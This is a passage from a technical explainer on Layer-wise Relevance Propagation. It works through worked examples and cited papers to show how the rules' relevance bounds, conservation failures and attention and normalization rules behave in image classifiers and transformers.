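| LRP-z+ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

All four maps sum to 1.

### The bound for LRP-αβ

Under LRP-αβ, a neuron's positive shares sum to α = 1 + β and its negative shares to −β. Its amplification factor is therefore 1 + 2β, so each layer multiplies the mass by at most 1 + 2β. After t layers,

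M ≤ (1 + 2β)ᵗ · |f|

When f = 1, the positive scores sum to (M + 1)/2 and the negative scores sum to −(M − 1)/2. The positive sum is therefore at most ((1 + 2β)ᵗ + 1)/2, and the negative sum is at least −((1 + 2β)ᵗ − 1)/2. For β = 1 and t = 2, the mass M is at most 9, the positive sum is at most 5 and the negative sum is at least −4. The example network reaches all three limits.

Deeper networks can reach them too. Suppose a layer computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂). It maps (1, 1) to (1, 1), so one can stack any number of these layers and put an output of 2h₁ − h₂ on top. One neuron in each layer then has positive relevance and the other negative, nothing cancels, and with β = 1 the mass triples at every layer. After 20 layers it is about 3.5 billion, although the output is still 1. LRP-0 produces the same growth here, because its shares are also 2 and −1.

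Binder and colleagues prove a similar result in their Lemma 7. They start from a relevance of 1 instead of f and show that the positive scores sum to at most 2ᵗ⁻¹(1 + β)ᵗ and the negative ones to at least −2ᵗ⁻¹β(1 + β)ᵗ⁻¹. For β = 1, the two sets of limits compare as follows:

| Layers | Positive part, from the mass | Positive part, Lemma 7 | Negative part, from the mass | Negative part, Lemma 7 |
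|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | −4 | −4 |
| 3 | 14 | 32 | −13 | −16 |
| 10 | 29,525 | 524,288 | −29,524 | −262,144 |

The lemma is correct but looser, because its limits grow by a factor of 2 + 2β per layer instead of 1 + 2β. Its proof bounds the positive and negative sums separately. If these are P and −N in one layer, the positive sum in the next is at most (1 + β)P + βN. To keep the formula simple, the proof then replaces the second term with one as large as the first, and it never uses the fact that P − N is always 1. For β = 0 the formula would allow a positive part of 2ᵗ⁻¹, so Binder and colleagues treat that case separately and note that the scores stay between 0 and 1.

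### Why the size of the weights doesn't matter

The bound depends on β and the number of layers but not on the weights. Under both LRP-αβ and LRP-0, scaling all of a neuron's contributions by the same factor leaves their shares unchanged, because the factor cancels in each fraction. LRP-αβ also fixes the sum of the positive shares and the sum of the negative shares, so its amplification factor stays at 1 + 2β even when the negative contributions almost cancel the positive ones.

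Gibaru and Nyiri describe LRP-0 as LRP-αβ with a separate α and β for each neuron, equal to p/(p − q) and q/(p − q). At the example's output neuron, α is 4 and β is 3. In the earlier variant with a weight of −1.99 and an output of 0.02, they are 200 and 199, and the LRP-0 scores are about 700 times the output. With α fixed at 2 and β at 1, the scores are 0.1 and −0.08, which are still 5 and −4 times the output.

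The corresponding bound for gradients is the product of the sizes of all the layers' weight matrices, so it can be huge in a network with large weights. Binder and colleagues compare LRP-αβ to gradient clipping, which cuts off large gradients during training. They first tried to bound the growth of absolute relevance using singular values, which measure how much a matrix can stretch a vector. That bound didn't depend on the weights either, but unlike Lemma 7, it included a factor of √R for each layer with R outputs, which made it too loose to be useful.

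Every neuron in the example has one positive and one negative contribution, so LRP-αβ gives the scores 5f and −4f for any weights with the same signs, as long as both hidden neurons stay active. The map therefore doesn't show which weight is large. In real networks, the size of a contribution still matters relative to others of the same sign, but not relative to those of the opposite sign. Binder and colleagues argue that their result explains an earlier finding, that LRP maps change little when researchers replace a network's weights with random ones, starting from the output. They present this insensitivity as robustness, but someone who wants a map to reflect what a network has learned might see it as a drawback.

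### The condition on γ

LRP-γ doesn't fix the two totals, so its amplification factor depends on the balance between positive and negative contributions:

((1 + γ)p + q) / |(1 + γ)p − q|

The denominator is zero if q = (1 + γ)p. To rule this out, Binder and colleagues require in their Lemma 8 that γ > 1 and that

q < √γ · p

for every neuron with at least one positive contribution. Under this condition, the positive scores after t layers sum to at most

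2ᵗ⁻¹ · (1 + γ)/(1 + γ − √γ) · bᵗ⁻¹

and the negative ones to at least −2ᵗ⁻¹ · bᵗ⁻¹/(√γ − 1). Here b is the larger of (1 + γ)/(1 + γ − √γ) and 1/(√γ − 1), and for γ ≥ 4 it is always the first.

With γ = 4 in the example, the condition holds at all three neurons, since 3 < 2·4, 2 < 2·3 and 1 < 2·3. The lemma then bounds the positive part above by 5.56 and the negative part below by −3.33. The actual scores are about 1.37 and −0.37.

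Tracking the absolute mass again gives a tighter limit than the lemma does. Under the lemma's condition, the amplification factor is below (1 + γ + √γ)/(1 + γ − √γ), which is 1.22 for γ = 100, whereas the lemma's limits grow by a factor of 2.22 per layer for the same γ.

In a ReLU network the condition often holds automatically. An active ReLU neuron has a positive sum, so q < p if the bias counts as a contribution, and the factor is below 1 + 2/γ. For γ = 1 this bound is 3, and the factors in the example are 2.2, 2 and 1.4. For γ = 100 the bound is 1.02, so 50 such layers would multiply the mass by less than 2.7. The condition matters at an output neuron with a negative sum, in networks whose activation functions let negative values through, and when the backward pass omits the biases. In those cases the right γ depends on the contributions, so Binder and colleagues say that the bound for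 LRP-γ is not fully independent of the weights.

### A test on 1,000 images

Binder and colleagues wanted these bounds in order to study averages. In medical imaging, for example, people often run a model on many slightly altered copies of an image and average the results. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says how many copies are enough. If every score lies in a range of width w, the average is within a distance d of its expected value with probability 1 − δ once the number of copies reaches

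m = w² · ln(2/δ) / (2d²)

So a narrower range means fewer copies.

To test how quickly averages settle in practice, they used the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images and three classifiers, ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and Swin-V2-Tiny. For each image they made two batches of 25, 50 or 100 copies, either by randomly changing the colors, brightness and contrast or by adding random noise. They averaged the maps within each batch and measured the distance between the two averages. They divided the median distance for a gradient method by the median distance for LRP, so a ratio above 1 means the LRP averages agreed more closely.

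Maps with larger numbers have larger distances between them, so Binder and colleagues repeated the comparison after scaling each average map to a length of 1. The ranges below cover the three classifiers, both kinds of alteration and all batch sizes.

| Compared with LRP-αβ | β = 0 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient, unnormalized | 447 to 78,109 | 69 to 10,678 |
| Gradient times input, unnormalized | 337 to 38,075 | 52 to 5,210 |
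| Squared gradient, normalized | 2.1 to 5.1 | 0.9 to 2.2 |
| Gradient times input, normalized | 2.3 to 8.7 | 0.9 to 3.5 |

Normalization removes most of the large advantage in the first two rows, so that advantage mainly reflects the scale of the numbers. After normalization, the advantage is consistent for β = 0 but smaller and less reliable for β = 1. With color changes on EfficientNet, for example, gradient times input did slightly better than β = 1 at every batch size. The ranking of the two settings fits the theory, in which β = 0 keeps the mass constant and β = 1 lets it grow, but Binder and colleagues point out that the theory does not cover normalized maps.

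Binder and colleagues also tested LRP-γ with γ = 100 and γ = 1,000. It did well on the two convolutional networks in most normalized comparisons, but on the Swin transformer the normalized ratios were 0.2 to 0.8, so both gradient methods settled faster. They did not check whether the condition on γ held in these networks. For LRP-αβ, they set the biases to zero in the backward pass.

The bounds are also far too loose to predict the measured distances. For a network with 50 layers and β = 1, Lemma 7 gives a range of about 10³⁰, for which Hoeffding's inequality would require an impractically large number of copies. Even for β = 0, where the range is 1, it takes 185 copies to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% probability. That error is far larger than the average score, which is at most 0.00002 in an image with 50,000 pixels. The test therefore supports the claim that LRP averages converge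 faster, but not using the bounds to choose the number of copies. Binder and colleagues don't claim that faster convergence makes LRP the better method overall.

### How close real networks come to the worst case

Gibaru and Nyiri extend the bound to networks with connections that skip layers. They show that the total absolute relevance at the input is at most |f| · cᴸ, where c is the largest amplification factor of any neuron and L is the length of the longest path. With α = 2 and β = 1, c is 3. VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, so the bound is 3¹⁶ · |f|, or about 43 million times the absolute value of the output.

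Their measurements on 200 photographs suggest a far smaller number. With α = 2 and β = 1, the biases absorbed 32% of the output on average, leaving 68% for the pixels, and 20% of the relevance in the pixel maps was negative. If one image had exactly these averages, its positive scores would sum to 0.91 times the output and its negative scores to −0.23 times, so the absolute mass of the pixels would be about 1.1 times the output. This estimate is rough because it combines averages over many images, but no reasonable correction would bring it near 43 million.

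The gap comes mostly from cancellation. A neuron with contributions of both signs always sends out three times its absolute relevance, so without cancellation the total would triple at nearly every layer. In a real network, each neuron feeds many others, some with positive and some with negative relevance, and the relevance it receives back from them largely cancels. The worst case requires each neuron to receive relevance of only one sign, as in the example, where x₁ receives only positive relevance and x₂ only negative.

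Positive and negative relevance are not guaranteed to cancel. Gibaru and Nyiri report amplification in their experiments with image classifiers. Conservation holds whether or not absolute relevance grows, so the only way to measure the growth is to sum the absolute values.

### Shares that grow without limit

An LRP-0 share is zᵢⱼ/zⱼ, so it grows without limit when the neuron's sum zⱼ approaches zero while the contribution zᵢⱼ does not. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), an earlier paper by Gibaru and Nyiri, gives this as a reason to look for a different rule.

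If every layer uses LRP-0 and every hidden neuron is a ReLU, LRP-0 equals gradient times input, because each neuron's activation cancels the sum that its shares divide by. The neuron's relevance therefore shrinks exactly as fast as its shares grow, so the relevance it passes on stays finite even when the shares are huge, although it can still be large compared with f.

For example, if x₂ is 0.34 in the first network and x₁ stays at 1, then h₁ is 2.32, h₂ is −1 + 1.02 = 0.02, and f is 9.25. The shares of h₂ are −50 and 51, but its relevance is only −1.5 · 0.02 = −0.03, so it passes 1.5 to x₁ and −1.53 to x₂. The final scores are 13.5 for x₁ and −4.25 for x₂.

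Researchers often use different rules in different layers, and then the two effects may no longer cancel. Suppose the output neuron uses LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1, and the hidden neurons use LRP-0. h₂ makes the only negative contribution to the output, so it receives all of the negative relevance, −9.25, however small its activation is. Its shares are −50 and 51, so it passes on 462.5 and −471.75. The final scores are about 486 and −477, which still sum to 9.25. At x₂ = 0.334 the score of x₁ is about 4,690, and it keeps growing as x₂ approaches 1/3.

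Using LRP-αβ in both layers avoids this. The scores at x₂ = 0.34 are then 46.25 and −37, again 5 and −4 times the output. They can still jump when x₂ falls below 1/3, because h₂ switches off and leaves h₁ as the only contribution. If h₁ then receives all the relevance, the scores change from 5f and −4f to 2f and −f. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that when a single ReLU switches on, LRP-αβ scores can jump only if that neuron makes the first contribution of its sign to some neuron above it.

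Other combinations are safe. For ReLU networks with a positive output, Gibaru and Nyiri show that a neuron's relevance under LRP-z+ is at most its activation times a number that depends only on the weights above it. LRP-0 can then safely split that neuron's relevance, because the relevance goes to zero as the activation does. A similar calculation works for LRP-γ with γ > 0, because its denominator is at least γp at every active neuron. The danger arises when the rule in the layer above gives a neuron a fixed amount of relevance regardless of its activation, as LRP-αβ does for a lone negative contribution.

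## When the total itself changes: biases, stabilizers, one-signed neurons and residual connections

The bounds so far assume that each neuron's shares sum to 1 and that the relevance of the biases counts toward the total. At least one of these assumptions usually fails. A heatmap shows only pixels, so it omits the relevance of the biases. Some rules are designed to pass on less than a neuron's full relevance, and others pass on too much or too little when a neuron has an unusual mix of contributions.

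When something absorbs part of the relevance on its way to the input, the total can grow as well as shrink if relevance is signed. A common fallback is the weaker claim that losses can only lower the total, but this is guaranteed only for non-negative relevance. The usual vocabulary encourages the claim. For example, *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), which extends LRP to transformers, the architecture behind large language models, describes a bias as absorbing part of a neuron's relevance, "reducing the amount of relevance per distribution step".

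### When losses can only lower the total

Write cⱼ for the sum of neuron j's shares without the bias. This is the fraction of its relevance that the neuron passes on to the layer below. The calculation that proved conservation now gives

Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ cⱼRⱼ = Σⱼ Rⱼ − Σⱼ (1 − cⱼ)Rⱼ

The last sum is the relevance lost in this layer. If no Rⱼ is negative and no cⱼ is above 1, every term in that sum is zero or positive, so the total can't rise. If the shares are also non-negative, the new relevances are too, and the same argument can be repeated for the next layer. Under these conditions, the input scores sum to a value between 0 and f.

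Without them, the total can rise in two ways. A neuron with positive relevance can pass on more than it has, so that cⱼ is above 1. Or a neuron with negative relevance can pass on less negative relevance than it has, which raises the total just as writing off a $3 debt raises the sum of all bank balances by $3.

### Biases

A neuron with a single contribution of 3 and a bias of −2 has an output of 1. LRP-0 assigns a relevance of 3 to the input and −2 to the bias. These scores sum to the output only if the bias is counted, since the input's relevance alone is three times the output. If the bias were +2, the output would be 5 and the input would still receive 3, so the total without the bias would fall from 5 to 3.

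Under LRP-z+, a bias can lower the total relevance but never raise it. The rule ignores a bias of −2, so the input receives all of the relevance, but a bias of +2 receives 2/5 of it.

When Gibaru and Nyiri applied LRP-0 to VGG-16, the biases received 92% of the output on average, so the pixel scores summed to only about 8% of it. Under LRP-z+, the biases received 16% on average.

Achtibat and colleagues describe three ways to treat this relevance. One can count it as preserved, as Bach and colleagues do, by treating each bias as an extra neuron. One can divide it equally among the neuron's inputs. Or one can leave the bias out of the calculation altogether. For a neuron with contributions of 4 and −1, a bias of −2 and a relevance of 1, the results under LRP-0 are:

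| Treatment of the bias | First input | Second input | Sum of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own relevance of −2 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Divided equally among the inputs | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Left out | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1 |

The last two treatments restore the total, but both can distort the scores. Equal division gives relevance even to an input that contributes nothing, such as a pixel with value 0. Leaving out the bias changes the denominator and can flip its sign. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 1 and −3 and a bias of 3. It is active, with a sum of 1, but its contributions alone sum to −2. The shares are then −0.5 and 1.5, so if the neuron's relevance is positive, the input that lowers its activation gets a positive score and the one that raises it gets a negative score.

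### The stabilizer in LRP-ε

LRP-ε avoids division by very small sums by adding a positive constant ε to the size of the denominator:

sᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))

With the bias included, the shares sum to |zⱼ| / (|zⱼ| + ε), which is always below 1. Every neuron therefore passes on only part of its relevance, but the total across neurons can still rise.

For example, let f = h₁ − 3h₂ with h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 1, so f = 1. Suppose the output neuron uses LRP-0 and the hidden neurons, which have no biases, use LRP-ε with ε = 1. The hidden relevances are 4 and −3. The first neuron passes on 4/5 of its relevance, or 3.2, and the second passes on 1/2, or −1.5. The total rises from 1 to 1.7 because the stabilizer removes a larger fraction of the relevance at neurons with smaller sums, and the second neuron has both the smaller sum and the negative relevance.

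If the output neuron also uses ε = 1, the hidden relevances are 2 and −1.5, and the hidden neurons pass on 1.6 and −0.75. The total then falls from 1 to 0.5 in one layer and rises to 0.85 in the next.

The equality holds again if the stabilizer is counted as an extra input with a contribution of ε · sign(zⱼ). In the first version of the example, the stabilizers receive 0.8 and −1.5, and 1.7 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 1. Achtibat and colleagues also describe ε as acting like a bias, and call the relevance it absorbs negligible if ε is much smaller than the neuron's output. That condition can fail for neurons whose sums are close to zero, which are the neurons the stabilizer is meant for.

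The previous section's example of mixed rules used LRP-αβ at the output and LRP-0 in the hidden layer. With x₂ = 0.34, the scores were about 486 and −477, with a sum of 9.25. Switching the hidden layer to LRP-ε, with a stabilizer of ε = 0.01, reduces the magnitude of both scores by about a third, to about 332 and −320, but raises their sum by about a third, to 12.25.

The sign of ε also matters. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* gives the rule with a positive ε, which works for active ReLU neurons because their sums are positive. But for a sum of −1 and ε = 0.5, the denominator would be −0.5, and the neuron would pass on twice its relevance.

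### Neurons whose contributions all have the same sign

Under LRP-αβ, a neuron's shares sum to 1 only if it has contributions of both signs. If it has no negative contributions, the rule's fraction for them is 0/0. According to Gibaru and Nyiri, implementations drop the negative term, so the shares sum to α. With α = 2, the neuron passes on double its relevance. If a neuron has only negative contributions, its shares sum to −β, and with β = 1 it passes on its relevance with the sign reversed.

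Gibaru and Nyiri note that the literature leaves this assumption implicit. Their earlier paper, *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also lists LRP-αβ among the rules that guarantee conservation, without mentioning one-signed neurons.

They illustrate the problem with a small network that has inputs x₁ = −2 and x₂ = 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) = 0

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + 1) = 4

f = h₁ + 2h₂ + x₁ = 0 + 8 − 2 = 6

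The last term in f connects x₁ directly to the output. With α = 2 and β = 1, the output neuron sends 12 to h₂, its only positive contribution, and −6 directly to x₁. The contributions to h₂ are all positive, with 2 from x₁, 1 from x₂ and 1 from the bias, so the usual rule doubles h₂'s relevance to 24 and splits it into 12, 6 and 6. Adding the −6 from the direct connection reduces x₁'s relevance to 6. x₁, x₂ and the bias then have 6 each, which makes the total 18 instead of 6.

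Gibaru and Nyiri propose a fallback rule to repair this. A neuron whose contributions all have the same sign splits its relevance in proportion to them, whatever α and β are. At h₂ this is the same as LRP-z+, so the relevance of 12 splits into 6, 3 and 3. The final scores are 0 for x₁, 3 for x₂ and 3 for the bias, which sum to 6. The fallback changes the ranking of the scores as well as their scale, since x₁ drops from a tie for the highest score to zero.

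One-signed neurons occur in ordinary networks. Average pooling, for example, replaces a group of activations with their mean, so every activation gets a positive weight. After a layer of ReLUs, no contribution can be negative, so LRP-αβ would double the relevance at every active pooling neuron unless it had a fallback or a separate pooling rule.

The fallback still allows the jumps described in the previous section, which can occur when a neuron gets its first contribution of the other sign. Gibaru and Nyiri change the output of their network to f = −h₁ + 2h₂ − x₁, which is 10 at the same input. The output neuron then has only positive contributions, and the scores of x₁, x₂ and the bias are 6, 2 and 2. If x₂ increases slightly, h₁ becomes active and makes a tiny negative contribution to f. Because this is the only negative contribution, h₁ receives a relevance of −10, and the scores jump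 to about 22, −16 and 4. Both sets of scores sum to the output, which barely changes.

### How LRP-z+ loses almost half of the output

LRP-z+ distributes a neuron's relevance only among its positive contributions, so it fails when there are none. In a ReLU network, this can't happen to an active hidden neuron if the bias counts as a contribution, because the neuron's contributions then have a positive sum. But ConvNeXt-Tiny has hidden values of both signs, and it has residual sums, which add a block's output to its input. If the two terms of such a sum are −2 and −1, LRP-z+ passes no relevance to either.

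Gibaru and Nyiri found that LRP-z+ lost a median of 45% of ConvNeXt-Tiny's output at these sums across 200 photographs. The weaker claim still holds here, because LRP-z+ has no negative shares and the total could only fall. But at that median loss, a pixel with 10% of the remaining relevance would have about 5.5% of the output, and a map scaled to its own maximum wouldn't show the difference.

With the fallback, the same rule and LRP-αβ with α = 2, β = 1 both conserved the output, but the absolute mass of LRP-αβ grew to a median of 21 times the output. The fallback therefore restores the total but not the bounds on single scores.

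### Division by zero in LRP-γ

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* also says that LRP-γ guarantees conservation. This is true as long as the denominator isn't zero. A neuron with contributions of 4 and −5 is a counterexample when γ = 0.25, the value the paper uses in its tests. The rule multiplies the positive contribution by 1.25, so the denominator is 5 − 5 = 0, although the neuron's actual sum is −1.

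Adding a stabilizer of 0.01 makes the division possible, but the inputs then receive shares of 500 and −500. These sum to 0, so the neuron's relevance disappears from the total.

LRP-γ can also reverse the signs of the scores while conserving the total. Suppose the output neuron has contributions of 4 and −4.5, so that f = −0.5. LRP-0 gives scores equal to the contributions. LRP-γ increases the positive contribution to 5, which makes the denominator 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 and gives scores of −5 and 4.5. These also sum to −0.5, but both signs are reversed. This happens whenever the sum of the contributions is negative and the boost to the positive ones makes the denominator positive.

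### Residual connections

ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers, made residual sums common. Each block computes F(x) + x, where F is a few layers and x reaches the sum through a skip connection that bypasses them. Some skip connections multiply x by a matrix to make it the same size as F(x).

In the backward pass, LRP has to divide the relevance of the sum between the two branches. Software that computes gradients sends the full value down both branches, because the derivative of a sum with respect to each term is 1. Doing the same with relevance would double the total at every block. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, so the total could grow by a factor of 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

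In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024) propose two ways to divide the relevance between the skip connection and the block. Symmetric splitting gives half to each branch. Ratio-based splitting gives each branch a share proportional to the absolute value of its output. If the skip connection outputs s and the block outputs m, their shares are |s| / (|s| + |m|) and |m| / (|s| + |m|). Both methods conserve the total, and neither branch receives more than the whole, because the shares are non-negative and sum to 1.

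One can also treat the sum as an ordinary neuron with two contributions and apply any LRP rule to it. For a sum with a relevance of 1, the branches receive:

| Rule | Terms 4 and −3 | Terms 2 and 1 | Terms −2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4, −3 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| LRP-z+ | 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.33 | nothing |
| LRP-αβ (α = 2, β = 1), no fallback | 2, −1 | 1.33, 0.67 | −0.67, −0.33 |
| LRP-αβ with the fallback | 2, −1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.33 |
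| Ratio-based splitting | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Symmetric splitting | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

When both terms have the same sign, ratio-based splitting agrees with LRP-0, so it would also avoid the loss that Gibaru and Nyiri found on ConvNeXt-Tiny. When the signs differ, it matches the absolute-value rule that Bach and colleagues rejected, so a block that lowers the sum still receives positive relevance.

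Otsuki and colleagues say that the original LRP can handle skip connections that copy their input but can't be applied directly to those that rescale it. The difficulty seems to be in the implementation, because multiplying by a matrix is just another linear layer and Gibaru and Nyiri's proof of conservation covers any network without loops.

Otsuki and colleagues use LRP-z+ in the other layers. After comparing versions of the method with parts changed or removed, they recommend ratio-based splitting at every skip connection. They also considered sending all the relevance through the block when the skip connection only copies its input. Both rules conserve the total, but their final maps don't. They found that the raw scores were too concentrated in irrelevant regions, so they rounded them to a small number of levels, which generally changes the sum.

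### Conservation up to a factor

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* takes a different approach and removes the denominator that causes most of these problems. In a fully connected layer, a neuron j with Mⱼ inputs passes on

zᵢⱼ · Rⱼ / Mⱼ

to input i. The paper calls this rule R-LRP. It has no parameters to tune, and it can't blow up when contributions cancel. The paper says that the input scores sum to the output up to a factor that is the same for all inputs.

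In the first example network, where the output is 1, this rule gives h₁ a relevance of 4/2 = 2 and h₂ a relevance of −3/2 = −1.5. The inputs then receive

R(x₁) = (3 · 2 + (−1) · (−1.5)) / 2 = 3.75

R(x₂) = (−2 · 2 + 3 · (−1.5)) / 2 = −4.25

The totals of the three layers are 1, 0.5 and −0.5, so the factor is −0.5 and the total changes sign. If x₂ is 0 instead, the output is 12 and the input total is 108, so the factor is 9. Any nonzero total equals the output times some factor, so conservation up to a factor guarantees very little unless the factor is known in advance.

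R-LRP weights paths by activation. The activations of the hidden neurons cancel along each path under LRP-0 but not under R-LRP, so R-LRP gives paths through h₂ (activation 2) twice the weight of paths through h₁ (activation 1). A barely active neuron therefore has little influence on the map. This explains the rule's stability, but the scores are no longer parts of the output.

For residual blocks, the paper computes scores for the two branches separately. Visible artifacts appeared when the two sets of scores differed in magnitude, so the paper rescales each branch until its scores have the same sum at the start of the block as at the end. This means dividing by the branch's original sum, which can be small, and the abstract names ResNet skip connections as the exception to its claim of avoiding division by small values. For example, if a branch has scores of 5 and −4.9, which sum to 0.1,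 but needs a sum of 1, the rescaling turns them into 50 and −49.

The paper's tests compare rankings of pixels, which don't change when every score is multiplied by the same positive factor. In a test on a modified set of handwritten digits, only the highest-scoring pixels were kept and the rest were set to black, to measure how often a small network still recognized the digit. For all the LRP rules tested, accuracy dipped when between about 20% and 80% of the pixels were kept. When pixels were ranked by the absolute value of their R-LRP scores instead, keeping 5% of them was enough for over 98% accuracy on every digit. Pixels with negative scores therefore seem to carry information that this network needs, although a ranking by absolute value doesn't show whether they count for or against the digit.

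### Attention multiplies two activations

In a transformer, each token, such as a word or a patch of an image, collects information from other tokens through attention. A simplified version with one number per token is

O = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

The values vᵢ come from the tokens, and the attention weights aᵢ determine how much each token counts. The network computes the aᵢ from the input, so they are activations too, unlike the weights in an ordinary layer. Both factors of each product aᵢvᵢ can therefore receive relevance.

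Gradient times input assigns aᵢvᵢ to each of aᵢ and vᵢ, because the derivative of the product with respect to one factor is the other factor. Each product therefore counts twice, and the total doubles. Achtibat and colleagues report that two earlier adaptations of LRP to attention also fail to conserve relevance at this step.

Their solution is to give each factor half. They justify this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that starts with both factors at zero, introduces them in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. The first factor adds nothing because the other is still zero, so the last adds the whole product. Each factor comes last in half of the orders, so each gets half of the product.

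For example, suppose that two tokens have values of 4 and −2 and an attention weight of 0.5 each, so that O = 2 − 1 = 1. If O has a relevance of 1, the two products have relevances of 2 and −1. Each product's relevance is split equally between its attention weight and its value, so the weights receive 1 and −0.5 and the values receive the same, for a total of 1.

Halving corrects the total, but contributions from different tokens can still cancel. If the second value is −3.9, O is only 0.05. For the same relevance of 1, the products have relevances of 40 and −39, so the two values receive 20 and −19.5. Together they receive 0.5, half of the total. In general, any method that divides the relevance between the two groups in non-negative fractions keeps each group's sum between 0 and the total, provided that the total isn't negative. Individual scores within a group can still fall outside that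 range.

Other methods avoid the product. According to Achtibat and colleagues, Ali and colleagues (2022) stop relevance from flowing back through the calculation of the attention weights. The weights then behave like constants, so the sum is an ordinary linear layer and LRP-0 conserves the total. But the map can't show why the model attended to one token instead of another. Achtibat and colleagues also describe a 2021 method by Chefer and colleagues that weights attention by a combination of gradients and LRP-like scores. They say the result approximates a mean squared relevance, so it is no longer a division of the output.

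### Softmax

To include the attention weights, LRP needs a rule for the softmax, the function that turns a list of scores xᵢ into positive weights sᵢ that sum to 1. Achtibat and colleagues approximate the function by a straight line at the actual input and get

Rᵢ(in) = xᵢ · (Rᵢ(out) − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ(out))

This rule is designed not to conserve the total. When all N scores are zero, the softmax still gives each a weight of 1/N, so Achtibat and colleagues argue that part of its output comes from a hidden bias rather than the inputs. They say most variants that enforce strict conservation here can become numerically unstable, which they also saw in preliminary experiments.

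The hidden bias can raise the total even if all the incoming relevance is non-negative. Suppose one of 100 tokens has a score of 2 and the others have 0. That token's weight is about 0.07. If this weight has a relevance of 1 and the other weights have none, the token's score receives 2 · (1 − 0.07) ≈ 1.86 and the other scores receive nothing. The total rises from 1 to 1.86, so the hidden bias must have absorbed −0.86.

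Adding 10 to all 100 scores wouldn't change the attention weights. The total would still be 1.86, but the first score would now receive about 11.17 and the other 99 would together receive about −9.31. The absolute mass therefore depends on a constant that doesn't affect the model's output.

### Layer normalization

Transformers and ConvNeXt-Tiny also use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean from a layer's values and divides them by their standard deviation. A learned scale and bias usually follow. Doubling all the inputs also doubles the standard deviation, so the output stays the same.

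This is a problem for gradient times input. The sum of its scores measures how much the output changes when all the inputs grow by the same small percentage. Here the output barely changes, so the scores sum to almost zero and nearly all the relevance goes to a hidden bias. Achtibat and colleagues credit Ali and colleagues with the result that the bias receives exactly Var / (Var + ε) of the relevance, where Var is the variance of the inputs and ε is the small constant the layer adds to it. For a variance of 1 and the common choice ε = 10⁻⁶, only about a millionth of the relevance reaches the inputs.

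Ali and colleagues treat the standard deviation as a constant, so the division affects each value separately and each value can pass its relevance straight down. Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule from deep Taylor decomposition, using zero as the reference point. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so they handle it with LRP-ε, but the resulting shares can be large. For inputs of 10 and 11, the mean is 10.5 and the first output is 10 − 10.5 = −0.5. The inputs contribute 5 and −5.5 to that output, so their shares are −10 and 11.

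Gibaru and Nyiri also hold the standard deviation constant on ConvNeXt-Tiny, which is one reason LRP-0 and gradient times input differ there. The two methods' maps had a rank correlation of only 0.12. To compare their faithfulness, Gibaru and Nyiri blurred patches of each image in order of relevance and measured how much faster the class score fell when the most relevant patches were blurred first. LRP-0 scored 0.216 and gradient times input scored 0.063. This supports the repair, but not conclusively, because the two methods also treat the network's activation function differently.

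### Conserving relevance one operation at a time

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, software that applies LRP to each basic operation, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, instead of to whole layers. A new architecture needs new rules only if it contains new operations. In 15 models, including image classifiers, language models and speech recognizers, DynamicLRP's rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 operations.

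Training software stores only the values it needs for gradients. The gradient of a sum doesn't depend on its terms, so the terms of a residual sum are no longer available when LRP has to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones this division, using what Lee and Millan Arias call a "promise", until it has recovered the terms from earlier operations. It then splits the relevance in proportion to the terms' absolute values, as Otsuki and colleagues do. If the terms are 3 and −2 and the relevance is 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.4, whereas LRP-0 would give them 3 and −2.

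Lee and Millan Arias state conservation as a principle for every operation, but a rule for an operation doesn't necessarily conserve relevance. Their linear layers use a stabilizer. For one language model, Flan-T5, they enable Achtibat and colleagues' attention rules. For a vision transformer, they skip the softmax and send relevance only through the final product in each attention layer. In a blurring test like the one above, but on a different scale, this version and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, while gradient times input scored about zero.

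## Passing relevance only through positive contributions

Negative shares allow an individual score to exceed the output and a loss of relevance in one layer to raise the total. LRP-z+ avoids both problems by splitting relevance among positive contributions only. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, arrived at almost the same rule from a model of human visual attention. They wanted to locate objects, such as an elephant in a photograph that also shows a zebra.

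### Relevance as the probability of a random walk

One can picture excitation backpropagation as a random walk backward through the network. The walk starts at the output neuron for the chosen class and moves down one layer at a time. From neuron j, it goes to neuron i with probability

P(i | j) = aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ

where the sum runs over the neurons with positive weights. Neurons with negative weights have probability zero. A neuron's score is the probability that the walk passes through it.

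These probabilities are the LRP-z+ shares, except that they leave out the bias. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 3, 1 and −2 and a bias of 1. LRP-z+ gives 60% of the relevance to the first input, 20% to the second and 20% to the bias. Excitation backpropagation gives 75% to the first input and 25% to the second.

The walk is an absorbing Markov chain, a random process that eventually reaches a state it can't leave, here a neuron in the lowest layer. The bounds on scores then follow from facts about probabilities, such as that no probability is above 1. If a neuron has no active inputs with positive weights, Zhang and colleagues set all its probabilities to zero. The walk stops there, so total relevance can decrease but can't increase.

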